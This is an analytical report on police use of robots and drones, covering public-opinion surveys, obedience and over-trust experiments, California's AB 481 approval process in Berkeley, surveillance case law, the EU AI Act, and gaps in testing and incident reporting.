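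In April 2023, Mayor Eric Adams blamed the earlier retreat on "a few loud people", as Matthews (2023) reported in *Eric Adams hails arrival of robot police dog called ‘creepy’*. The city had acquired two Digidogs. Ileana Mendez-Penate of Communities United for Police Reform objected that the police were buying "fancy tech" while New Yorkers could not get food stamps because city agencies lacked staff. Adams argued that anyone with a loved one held hostage would want a Digidog (New York Amsterdam News, 2023). That is probably true, but it doesn't answer Mendez-Penate's objection, because a family in that position would want anything that might help, whatever it cost.

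New York's fire department sent one of its own Spot robots into a collapsed car park in Manhattan a week after Adams spoke. The deployment seems to have drawn no comparable protest, which suggests that people objected more to the police having the robot than to the robot itself.

Under the NYPD's current rules, set out in *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), police may use the robot in emergencies such as hostage-takings, searches and chemical leaks. They may not use it for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement or crowd control, or to immobilise a vehicle or suspect. An officer at the scene controls it remotely throughout.

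As written, these rules answer much of the objection about surveillance, but outsiders can't easily check whether the police follow them. The police keep no video from the robot, which protects privacy but also removes the best evidence of what it was doing. Officers log the date, place and purpose of each deployment, but the policy does not require them to publish the log. In 2023 the police commissioner, Keechant Sewell, said the robot's return would be "transparent", but there seems to be no public count of its uses since then.

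Other forces bought the robot despite the protests. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada now use Spot.

### Approval of a purpose and approval of a machine

No large recent survey seems to have measured public opinion of police ground robots specifically. The closest evidence is about drones and number-plate readers, and it shows that people's opinions depend more on what the technology is used for than on the device itself.

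The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports that most of the 1,435 American adults surveyed in 2026 opposed police use of plate readers in their community, but nearly nine in ten accepted them for finding missing children. A 2013 survey reported by Fortune (2013) found a similar gap for drones. When the Cato Institute asked whether police should "regularly" use drones, most Americans agreed, but only 15 per cent agreed strongly.

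The most recent poll on police drones, GrowSF's *72% of Voters Back Police Drones and Cameras* (2026), comes from a San Francisco group that campaigns for these tools. The question covered drones and cameras together and specified that someone had already called 911. Police1's *72% of San Francisco voters support police use of drones, live cameras* reports that 25 per cent were opposed. YouGov (2018) also asked about drones sent to 911 calls, and respondents split almost evenly among three answers, presumably "good idea", "bad idea" and "don't know".

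| Survey | Who answered | Use | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Policing Institute, 2026 | 1,435 US adults | Plate readers to find missing children | 88% |
| National Policing Institute, 2026 | The same | Plate readers in their community | 35% |
| National Policing Institute, 2026 | The same | Plate readers to monitor protests | 18% |
| GrowSF, 2026 | 662 San Francisco voters | Drones and cameras after a 911 call | 72% |
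| YouGov, 2018 | 2,489 US adults | Drones to answer 911 calls | About a third |
| Cato Institute, undated | US adults | Regular police use of drones | 59% |
| Fortune, 2013 | US public | Drones for search and rescue | 88% |
| Fortune, 2013 | The same | Everyday drone use with no stated purpose | 43% |

Support for drones at emergency calls may have grown since 2018, but the two polls used different wording and San Francisco's voters are not typical Americans. Wording can matter a great deal. In the plate-reader survey, 54 per cent opposed the cameras, yet about six in ten would keep an existing programme, according to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition*.

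A police force can win approval for a machine by describing its most popular use and then use it for something else. For example, a drone bought to find lost children can also film a protest. A useful survey would ask about each use separately, including those the police have ruled out.

Beryl Lipton of EFF told Kelly that calling the robot a dog makes people comfortable with what is really police equipment. *A Drone by Any Other Name*, the most closely related experiment, gives this worry little support. Researchers gave 877 Americans short descriptions of drones and varied the wording. Support depended on the drone's purpose and on how trustworthy its user seemed, but not on what the drone was called. A robot that looks and moves like a dog might still affect people's support, even if the name doesn't.

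People may be less comfortable with robots that work in plain view, as traffic robots must. In a July 2026 survey reported by Semafor, most Americans were comfortable with robots in a shop's stock room, but only 39 per cent were comfortable with them at the self-checkout.

### Differences between groups and countries

Age made more difference than race, ethnicity or sex in the plate-reader survey. Opposition was 68 per cent among people aged 25 to 34 and 41 per cent among those aged 65 and over. Cato found the same pattern for drones, which 71 per cent of older people and 54 per cent of millennials supported. Race may still matter, because a national average can hide strong opposition in neighbourhoods that the police patrol heavily. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) cites research in which women tended to be less receptive to patrol robots than men were.

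People's view of their own police also matters. Baltimore's police used a contractor's aerial video in 2020 to investigate murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. *Community Perceptions, Concerns for Privacy, and Support for Law Enforcement Use* (2025), a survey of 769 residents, identified fear of crime and perceptions of police legitimacy as factors in support for the programme. If the same holds for robots, a force that people distrust cannot rely on a robot's friendly appearance to win their support. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Kelly that overusing robots would "further dehumanize police to the public" and weaken their ties with the community.

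Comparisons between countries are mostly guesswork, because no survey seems to have asked the public in, say, China and the United States the same question about police robots. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,194 police officers in China, rather than the general public, about two kinds of humanoid police robot, one for public service and one for fighting crime. Not everyone in China welcomes the robots. Chen, in *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources tenfold, study finds*, mentions a Chinese law researcher's warning that relying on them too much could cause a "crisis of trust and rights".

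### Whether people obey a robot guard

People who approve of a robot in a survey may not obey one in the street. Researchers in Sydney tested obedience on two Sunday afternoons by placing a robot in front of a public building's exit. It told people to use another exit 30 metres away. When it only spoke and held a sign, 29 of 37 people (78 per cent) obeyed. The researchers then took away the sign and had the robot rise and spread its arms at anyone who kept coming. This time 29 of 48 (60 per cent) obeyed.

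Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 13, and the missing sign may have mattered too, so the experiment does not prove that threatening gestures backfire, but it gives police no reason to build an aggressive robot. Shane Saunderson, a researcher quoted in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, thinks a robot in authority should behave more like a supportive colleague than a cold boss.

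The Sydney experiment had no human guard for comparison, but Derek Cormier and colleagues in Canada compared a robot with a person in an experiment described by Discover (2014). An experimenter called "Jim" told volunteers to rename hundreds of computer files, a task chosen to be tedious. For some, Jim was a 27-year-old man, and for others a robot 58 centimetres tall. Twelve of the 14 people with the human Jim continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with six of the 13 with the robot. The man was more effective, but nearly half the volunteers with the robot still obeyed it. Some may have felt they were really obeying the researchers behind it.

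People may be less willing to accept penalties than instructions from a robot. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites work by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot. It also describes the results on robots' authority as mixed. Hangzhou's robots cannot impose penalties, but they send the traffic police a record of anyone who ignores three reminders, so they only partly avoid this reluctance.

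### Why obedience is not trust

*Trust* in a machine is the expectation that it will do its job well. Trust is warranted if the machine's performance supports that expectation. *Compliance* is following the machine's instructions, for whatever reason.

Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, asked 50 people online what they would do if an unfamiliar robot approached them. Ninety-four per cent said they would follow it out of a building during a fire alarm if it told them to, but only 26 per cent said they would hand over their identity documents. Many of those who would follow the robot said they would not know where else to go, which does not indicate trust in it. These answers are also predictions, and people often behave differently in a real fire.

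In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran the best-known experiment on over-trust in robots. They had a robot guide volunteers to a room, then simulated a fire by filling the corridor with artificial smoke and setting off an alarm. All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, although it had just guided half of them badly. In small follow-up tests, some people followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway.

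Weerawardhana and colleagues object that people in a fire may feel they have no choice, and that Robinette's team may have prompted volunteers to talk about trust by asking about it. That is a fair criticism of the word "over-trust", but someone who follows a robot to a blocked exit is trapped whether they followed it out of trust or panic.

Researchers can separate warranted trust from compliance by having the robot give some wrong instructions. In an invented example, two groups each receive 100 correct and 100 wrong instructions. Both obey 90 of the correct ones, but the first group obeys 85 of the wrong ones and the second only 20. If the robot gave only correct instructions, the groups would appear equally obedient, although only the second can tell when the robot is wrong.

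People's ability to check a robot's traffic signals depends on what else they can see. A rider in Hangzhou can compare the robot's gestures with the traffic lights, but a driver approaching a crash in the dark usually has nothing to compare them with. A robot directing traffic there must therefore be much more reliable. Over-trust can also delay help, as it did when a bystander in Huntington Park relied on a police robot's emergency button instead of calling 911.

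### The Hangzhou officer's claim

Chen Sanchuan, a Hangzhou traffic officer, said people are more willing to accept the robots' reminders because these are "objective and direct", according to The Star's *Could ‘robo-cops’ replace some traffic police roles in China?* (2026). He added that the results were even better than with human officers.

People's Daily described a rider who moved back behind the stop line as soon as a robot asked. But Chen, a police officer, was directing traffic on the other side of the same junction, and the rider may have obeyed because an officer was watching.

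The published counts of warnings do not show how often people obeyed the robots. SUPCON's claim that offences fell does not show this either, and the size of the claimed fall is uncertain. The Citizen's *China deploys robots to help police control traffic* gives it as more than 45 per cent, while another copy of the same Reuters report, by Yang, Li and Baptista, gives more than 40.

Chen could still be right. A robot speaks to everyone in the same calm tone, and a rider may find it less embarrassing to be corrected by a machine. Moving back half a metre is also a small request. But a consistent robot can still be inaccurate and repeat the same mistake all day.

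The limited evidence from elsewhere suggests the opposite. Cormier's volunteers, given a dull office task, obeyed the man more than the robot. In *Comply or resist?*, Zhang and Bove cite a Norwegian survey in which fishers accepted remote monitoring, such as by drone, less than inspections by coastguards. They expected people to react to law-enforcement robots in the same way, and planned interviews in China to test this. An office task and a fishing inspection are not much like a polite reminder at a junction, so these findings do not refute Chen's claim, which remains untested.

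Hangzhou could test quite cheaply whether people obey its police robots. At one junction, the police would assign each hour at random to a robot, a human officer or a loudspeaker that plays the robot's words, with no other police in sight. Researchers would then use video to count how many people correct their offence within ten seconds. They would need to count each type of offence separately, since a rider who has left a helmet at home cannot comply. If the loudspeaker did as well as the robot, the police could save the cost of the robot's body.

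If officers persuaded 80 per cent of people and robots 85 per cent, a reliable comparison would need about 900 reminders from each. At its average rate since May, one robot gives that many in eight or nine days. The police should repeat the test some months later, when the novelty has worn off. To find out whether objectivity explains any difference, researchers could ask people afterwards, including those who had done nothing wrong, whether the reminder was fair.

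### Flight logs, dashboards and trust

Many people say openness would increase their support. In the plate-reader survey, 57.5 per cent said they would be more supportive if their police adopted the safeguards they had picked from a list, while 2.9 per cent said they would be less supportive. Independent audits were the most popular choice. In San Francisco, support for constant live cameras in open-air drug markets rose from 64 to 69 per cent when the question included civil-liberties protections.

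These answers are about imagined safeguards, and people who have just chosen their favourites are likely to say that those safeguards would help. Real information may have less effect. When the National Policing Institute gave people accurate but one-sided information about plate readers, their policy preferences moved by less than five percentage points in either direction.

Publishing records can also reduce trust, sometimes for good reason. Chula Vista's police publish records of their drone flights and stress that the drones respond to 911 calls. The magazine *Wired* analysed about 10,000 flights from July 2021 to September 2023, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones*. It could not link about one in ten of them to a specific call, and found that the cameras filmed poorer residents far more often than wealthier ones. Some of the unexplained flights may reflect poor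 record-keeping, and people in poorer districts may make more emergency calls. But the records are meant to let residents question the police, and *Wired*'s analysis gives them reason to ask for an explanation.

A dashboard can also make people trust a programme more than they should. Montgomery County's dashboard, for example, almost certainly excludes the wait before take-off from its drone response times.

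No study seems to have measured trust before and after a police force published its flight logs or opened a dashboard. A county could test the effect by sending a link to a random half of the households in a survey and questioning both halves a few months later. The survey should ask whether people opened the link, since many probably won't, and what they think the drones do. If the dashboard works, the households that received the link should understand the programme more accurately, even if some trust it less.

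## Who approves and checks police robots

Police forces decide what to publish on their drone dashboards, but in California they need approval from elected officials before they acquire or use a drone or ground robot. AB 481, a state law passed in 2021, sets this requirement. Berkeley's police asked for drones in 2026, and the city adopted rules for their use but did not acquire any.

### What AB 481 requires

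California's Assembly Bill 481 covers "military equipment", which includes armoured vehicles, tear gas and "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles", even ordinary camera drones. According to LAPD's *Assembly Bill 481*, the state changed the definition of military equipment in 2024, but Berkeley still treated drones as covered two years later. The words "remotely piloted" fit a bomb-disposal robot better than a patrol car that drives itself. A court might decide that the law covers the car anyway, but the legislature could make this clear by deleting those two words.

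The police must first write a policy that describes the equipment, its cost, its permitted uses, the training, who checks compliance and how people can complain. They must post it at least 30 days before a public hearing. The elected body may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy will protect the public's welfare and civil liberties. Any purchase must also be reasonably cost-effective.

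The police then report every year how they used the equipment, what it cost, and any complaints or violations. They hold a public meeting, and the elected body decides whether to renew its approval. In one such report, described by Tri-City Voice, police listed 12 drones that they had deployed 62 times, in cases ranging from burglaries to a missing-person search, and requested eight more. AB 481 does not require police to report whether the drones helped.

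AB 481 is weakest on enforcement. It sets no fine and names no state agency to enforce it, so if the elected body does nothing, residents have to ask a court to order the police to comply. *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*, by the Quaker campaign group AFSC, accuses the city's police of acquiring drones without the required approval and posting their first annual report about five months late. If that is right, the violations did little to set back police use of drones, since San Francisco was running a study of drones at emergency calls in 2026.

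The hearings give opponents a chance to speak. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes heated disputes and lists San Francisco, Berkeley, Santa Ana and Stockton among the cities where police want drones as first responders. New York City's law is weaker on this point. Police there must publish a policy before they use new surveillance technology, but the city council does not vote on it.

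### The police case in Berkeley

Berkeley had long refused to let its police have their own drones, though they could use other forces' drones in some emergencies. They used drones at least five times in 2024, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *City officials might actually let Berkeley police get drones* (2025).

The police argued that their own drones would reach emergencies sooner, warn officers of danger, make better use of scarce staff and reduce crime. A council proposal, City of Berkeley's *Unmanned Aerial Systems and Drones as First Responders* (2025), also listed calmer encounters with suspects and disaster preparation as expected benefits. On privacy, the police chief, Jennifer Louis, said the drones would fly only to specific calls, according to KTVU's *Berkeley delays vote on $2M Flock surveillance expansion*.

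Berkeley's drone contract would cost up to $750,000 over three years, according to the city's agenda papers (City of Berkeley, 2026). The supplier would be Flock Safety, which already ran the city's number-plate readers. The same package included fixed cameras and investigative software. Police said a single system would keep data safer than one assembled from several suppliers.

### What the independent review found

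Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, a civilian body, asked the Criminal Law & Justice Center at the University of California, Berkeley, to review the proposal. The board's agenda scheduled the presentation for 25 February (Berkeley Police Accountability Board, 2026). The centre's full report, which appeared in March in the board's *Regular Meeting Agenda Packet* (Berkeley Police Accountability Board, 2026), rated the main claims as follows.

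| Claim | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drones arrive sooner | Strong | In Chula Vista, about 3.5 minutes against 8 for patrol cars |
| Officers know more before they arrive | Moderate | Live video helps in some emergencies |
| Drones save officers' time | Moderate | Police report closing calls from the air, but nobody has confirmed a net saving |
| Drones reduce the use of force | Anecdotes only | The examples are single incidents |
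| Drones are cost-effective | Unverified | No independent audit exists |
| Drones help solve or reduce crime | None | No study shows that drones cause either |

These ratings seem fair, and the Montgomery County trial has since added support for the first. The centre's analysis of crime in San Francisco is much weaker. The centre compared the share of crimes that police solved before and after the city began using drones. For robbery, assault and burglary, where police often send drones, the average yearly improvement in that share grew from 3.3 percentage points to 3.9. For rape, arson and theft, where they seldom do, it grew from 1.2 points to 7.1.

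*Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), the February slides, lists this result among the main reasons to reject the programme: the share of cases solved rose more for low-drone crimes than for drone-heavy ones. But the result depends entirely on arson, where the share solved jumped from 9.2 to 27.1 per cent in a year. Without arson, the improvement for low-drone crimes falls from about 2.6 percentage points to 1.7, slightly less than the improvement for drone-heavy crimes. The centre warned that the comparison could not show cause and attributed the large swing to arson, but it should have left the result out of its headline findings.

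The centre's advice also changed. In February it recommended that the council reject the proposal or, failing that, allow a one-year pilot limited to violent crime, fires and search and rescue. In March it recommended a one-year pilot covering all 13 uses in the police's draft policy, with a research partner and measures of success fixed before launch. The evidence had hardly changed, so the new advice mostly reflected a different judgement.

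The March advice is better, because the city would learn nothing about the drones by rejecting them. But a year-long trial in one small city would mainly provide data on response times, for which there is already good evidence. Like the Montgomery trial, it would probably be too small to show any effect on the use of force.

The centre also wanted a complete ban on drones that can enter buildings. It correctly said that the draft policy had no rule on warrants for indoor flights, but a ban would prevent police from using a small drone to look into a room instead of sending in armed officers. Chula Vista's police fly drones indoors only where officers could lawfully enter or in an emergency. Berkeley could adopt that rule and clearly define an emergency.

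### Costs and the test of necessity

In its draft letter to the council, in the same packet, the board said that the police's cost figures were inconsistent. One document listed the drone lease at $100,000 for the first year, and another listed it at $125,000 a year. The figures also differed on whether radar was included or cost another $150,000 a year. Using the higher figures, the board estimated a running cost of $277,000 a year, excluding mobile connections, video storage and replacement drones.

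Three of the four models in the proposal came from the Chinese company DJI. In December 2025, federal regulators added foreign-made drones to a list that restricts approval of new equipment. The city could keep flying drones it had already bought but might have trouble replacing them.

The draft letter was also more accurate about AB 481 than the centre's report was. The centre described the legal test as whether benefits outweigh costs, but the law requires that there be no reasonable alternative, which can be harder to satisfy. The board wanted local figures on how often officers had needed a view from above, how long they had waited for another force's aircraft, and how many had been injured. A council needs such figures to judge whether drones are necessary.

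### What the city decided

On 7 May 2026, after hearing 156 speakers, Berkeley City Council voted 8 to 1 to approve amended policies for drones, but it did not approve the drone contract (*Annotated Agenda*, 2026). It told the city manager to quantify the need for drones and look for other suppliers. The policies allow drones at mass gatherings only in response to violent crime, when there is probable cause of a felony and an active threat of serious injury.

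The council also voted 5–4 to extend the plate-reader contract for a year and send the rest of the package, including drones, to competitive bidding. The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026) reports the bidding decision as part of the 8–1 vote, but the official record lists it under the 5–4 vote.

Distrust of Flock seems to have mattered more than the evidence on drones. Mayor Adena Ishii said she did not trust the company or the federal government, and others feared that immigration authorities would get the city's data. The board's letter says that in July 2025 a Flock search tool let other agencies query Berkeley's plate data for "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two immigration agencies. Flock's representative told the council that the company had fixed its data-sharing problems that year and that there had been no new breaches.

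Berkeley was right to set the rules before buying the machines, but the police should have included figures on the need for them in their proposal. The city also had a civilian board, a law school willing to help and many residents willing to stay late. AB 481 doesn't guarantee any of these, and a council without them could approve the same proposal in one evening.

### What police may watch from the air

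The Fourth Amendment limits police searches as well as police use of force. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police flew a plane 1,000 feet above a fenced garden and saw marijuana. The US Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone flying past could have seen the same thing. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it reached the same result for a helicopter at 400 feet.

These cases leave the legal position of drones uncertain. Four justices in *Riley* relied on the fact that the helicopter was flying where the law allowed, which would favour police flying a drone at 200 feet with federal permission. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote decided the case, asked instead whether the public regularly flew at that height. Under her test, people could lose privacy simply because drones had become common.

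Other cases give people more privacy protection. *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) requires police to get a warrant before scanning a home with a thermal camera, a sensor that many police drones carry. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) generally requires a warrant for long-term records of a phone's movements. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to Baltimore's aerial video programme and found it unconstitutional because the recordings let police reconstruct people's movements over many days. A single drone flight to a burglary is very different from the Baltimore programme, though an archive of thousands of flights is closer to it.

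In a pending California dispute, ACLU of Northern California's *Schmitz v Sonoma Complaint* alleges that Sonoma County's code inspectors have flown drones more than 700 times without warrants, often at 100 feet or less, and recorded fenced yards and views through windows. The inspectors are not police, but a ruling on low flights over homes would matter to police too, especially if it relied on California's constitution, which expressly protects privacy.

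### Recording on the way, and who may see it

A drone flying to a call passes over people who are not involved. Under *Ciraolo*, a brief view of their gardens is probably not a search, so their main protection is each force's own policy. Montgomery County's drones record only at the scene, while *Wired* reported that Chula Vista's drones record throughout the flight.

Audio recording needs separate rules. California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, with some exceptions for police. The centre criticised Berkeley's draft policy for not banning microphones.

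Recording a police drone's whole flight collects more information about bystanders, but it also lets outsiders who can get the video check where the pilot pointed the camera. In 2021 Arturo Castañares, publisher of the newspaper *La Prensa San Diego*, asked Chula Vista for a month of drone footage. The city refused, arguing that all of it was exempt from disclosure as records of police investigations.

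A California appeals court rejected that blanket claim in *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023). Footage is exempt if it is part of an investigation file or comes from a flight to find out whether someone has broken the law. The exemption does not automatically cover video from flights where nobody suspects a crime, such as those to a stranded motorist or a mountain lion. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to sort the footage and consider the city's argument that editing it to protect people's privacy would take too much work.

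The ruling helps only while the footage exists. Berkeley's draft policy would have deleted ordinary footage after 60 days, and the board wanted it deleted after seven. Under the board's limit, at least three-quarters of a month's ordinary footage would be gone by the end of that month. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most video quickly but keep every flight log and a small random sample of video for an independent auditor.

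### What the EU AI Act would reach

The European Union's AI Act regulates software by its use. It lists some uses as *high-risk*, which brings duties to manage risks, keep logs, test accuracy and provide human oversight. For most listed uses, including policing, the maker can assess its own compliance. The duties have not started because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in *The National Law Review*.

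The Act's policing list covers lie detectors and software that predicts offending, profiles suspects or judges the reliability of evidence. None of these describes a robot that spots a missing helmet, so Hangzhou's T2 would probably fall outside this part of the Act if a European city bought one. A phone-detection camera probably would too. Adding face recognition would change that, because the Act bans most live use of it by police in public places and treats many other uses as high-risk.

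The EU AI Act classes software that ranks emergency calls or decides where to send responders as high-risk. A system that launched drones automatically would probably qualify, but a drone that a person chooses to send would not. AI that detects stopped vehicles could also be high-risk, as a safety component of road traffic management. Cars and their eCall crash-alert systems fall mostly under separate vehicle laws.

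The Act would not cover the robot that killed Micah Johnson in Dallas, because an officer steered it and it needed no AI. Rules on the use of force are therefore still needed alongside the Act.

### Test courses for robots

NIST has also developed test methods for emergency robots, and the standards body ASTM International publishes these methods. An operator drives a robot repeatedly over ramps, stairs, gaps or blocks of uneven height, and testers record its speed and failures. Other tests measure how much detail its camera shows and the range of its radio link. For small drones, NIST places targets inside buckets so that the pilot can see them properly only when the drone is in the correct position.

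These test methods let a police force compare robots on the same course instead of relying on manufacturers' claims. They generally set no pass mark, because a bomb squad and a fire service need robots to do different things.

The tests also leave out most of what went wrong in the cases here. A K5 could score well on every ramp even if its emergency button were not connected. They do not measure how often a robot wrongly flags a rider for a violation, whether people obey it, or how it behaves with an injured person underneath. A useful addition would be a test on a staged street where some actors break the rules and others do not. Testers would count false alarms and missed detections, and time how long help takes to arrive.

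### Mandatory crash reports

Since 2021, an order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid a report by handing control to a person just before impact. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes until 2025, when the limit became five days. NHTSA publishes much of the reported information, which lets outsiders look for patterns.

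The order relies on companies to write their own reports, and Cruise left the dragging out of its report. Companies also do not have to state how many miles their cars drove, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

Miami-Dade's patrol car could come under the order once it drives itself on public roads. Sidewalk robots are not motor vehicles, and no comparable federal rule seems to require a report when one runs over a child's foot. A rule for police robots should require reports of hours of use, injuries, and failures that don't involve a collision, such as an emergency call that nobody answers or one that a drone pilot wrongly closes.

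### The checks on each system

In the table, "absent" means that no such check appears to exist or nobody has published it. Approval to fly or drive covers a machine's safety, not whether the police should have it.

| System | Approval before use | Performance standard | Incident reporting | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou traffic robots | Absent | Absent; "95 per cent accuracy" has no public definition | Absent | Absent |
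| English motorway speed cameras | Government type approval | Yes, but it missed the fault between cameras and signs | No public duty found | Yes, after the fault |
| K5 in New York | Published policy required, no council vote | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Miami-Dade patrol car | Sheriff's own decision | Absent | Federal crash reports possible once it drives itself | Absent; the car's developer promised one |
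| Chula Vista drones | Council vote under AB 481; federal flight waiver | Absent for results | To the FAA | No formal evaluation |
| Montgomery County drones | Federal flight waiver | Absent for results | To the FAA | University trial, full method unpublished |
| eCall | EU vehicle approval | Yes for making the call; absent for false alarms | Absent for missed or false calls | Finnish study |
| Phone crash detection | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
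| English stopped-vehicle radar | National Highways' own decision | Yes, with public targets | Results and outages go to the regulator | Partial; the regulator reviews the operator's tests |
| Cruise robotaxis | State permits | No numerical safety standard | Federal and state crash reports | After the crash, by firms that Cruise hired |
| Dallas police robot | Commanders' decision at the scene | Absent for use as a weapon | Grand jury, in secret | Absent |
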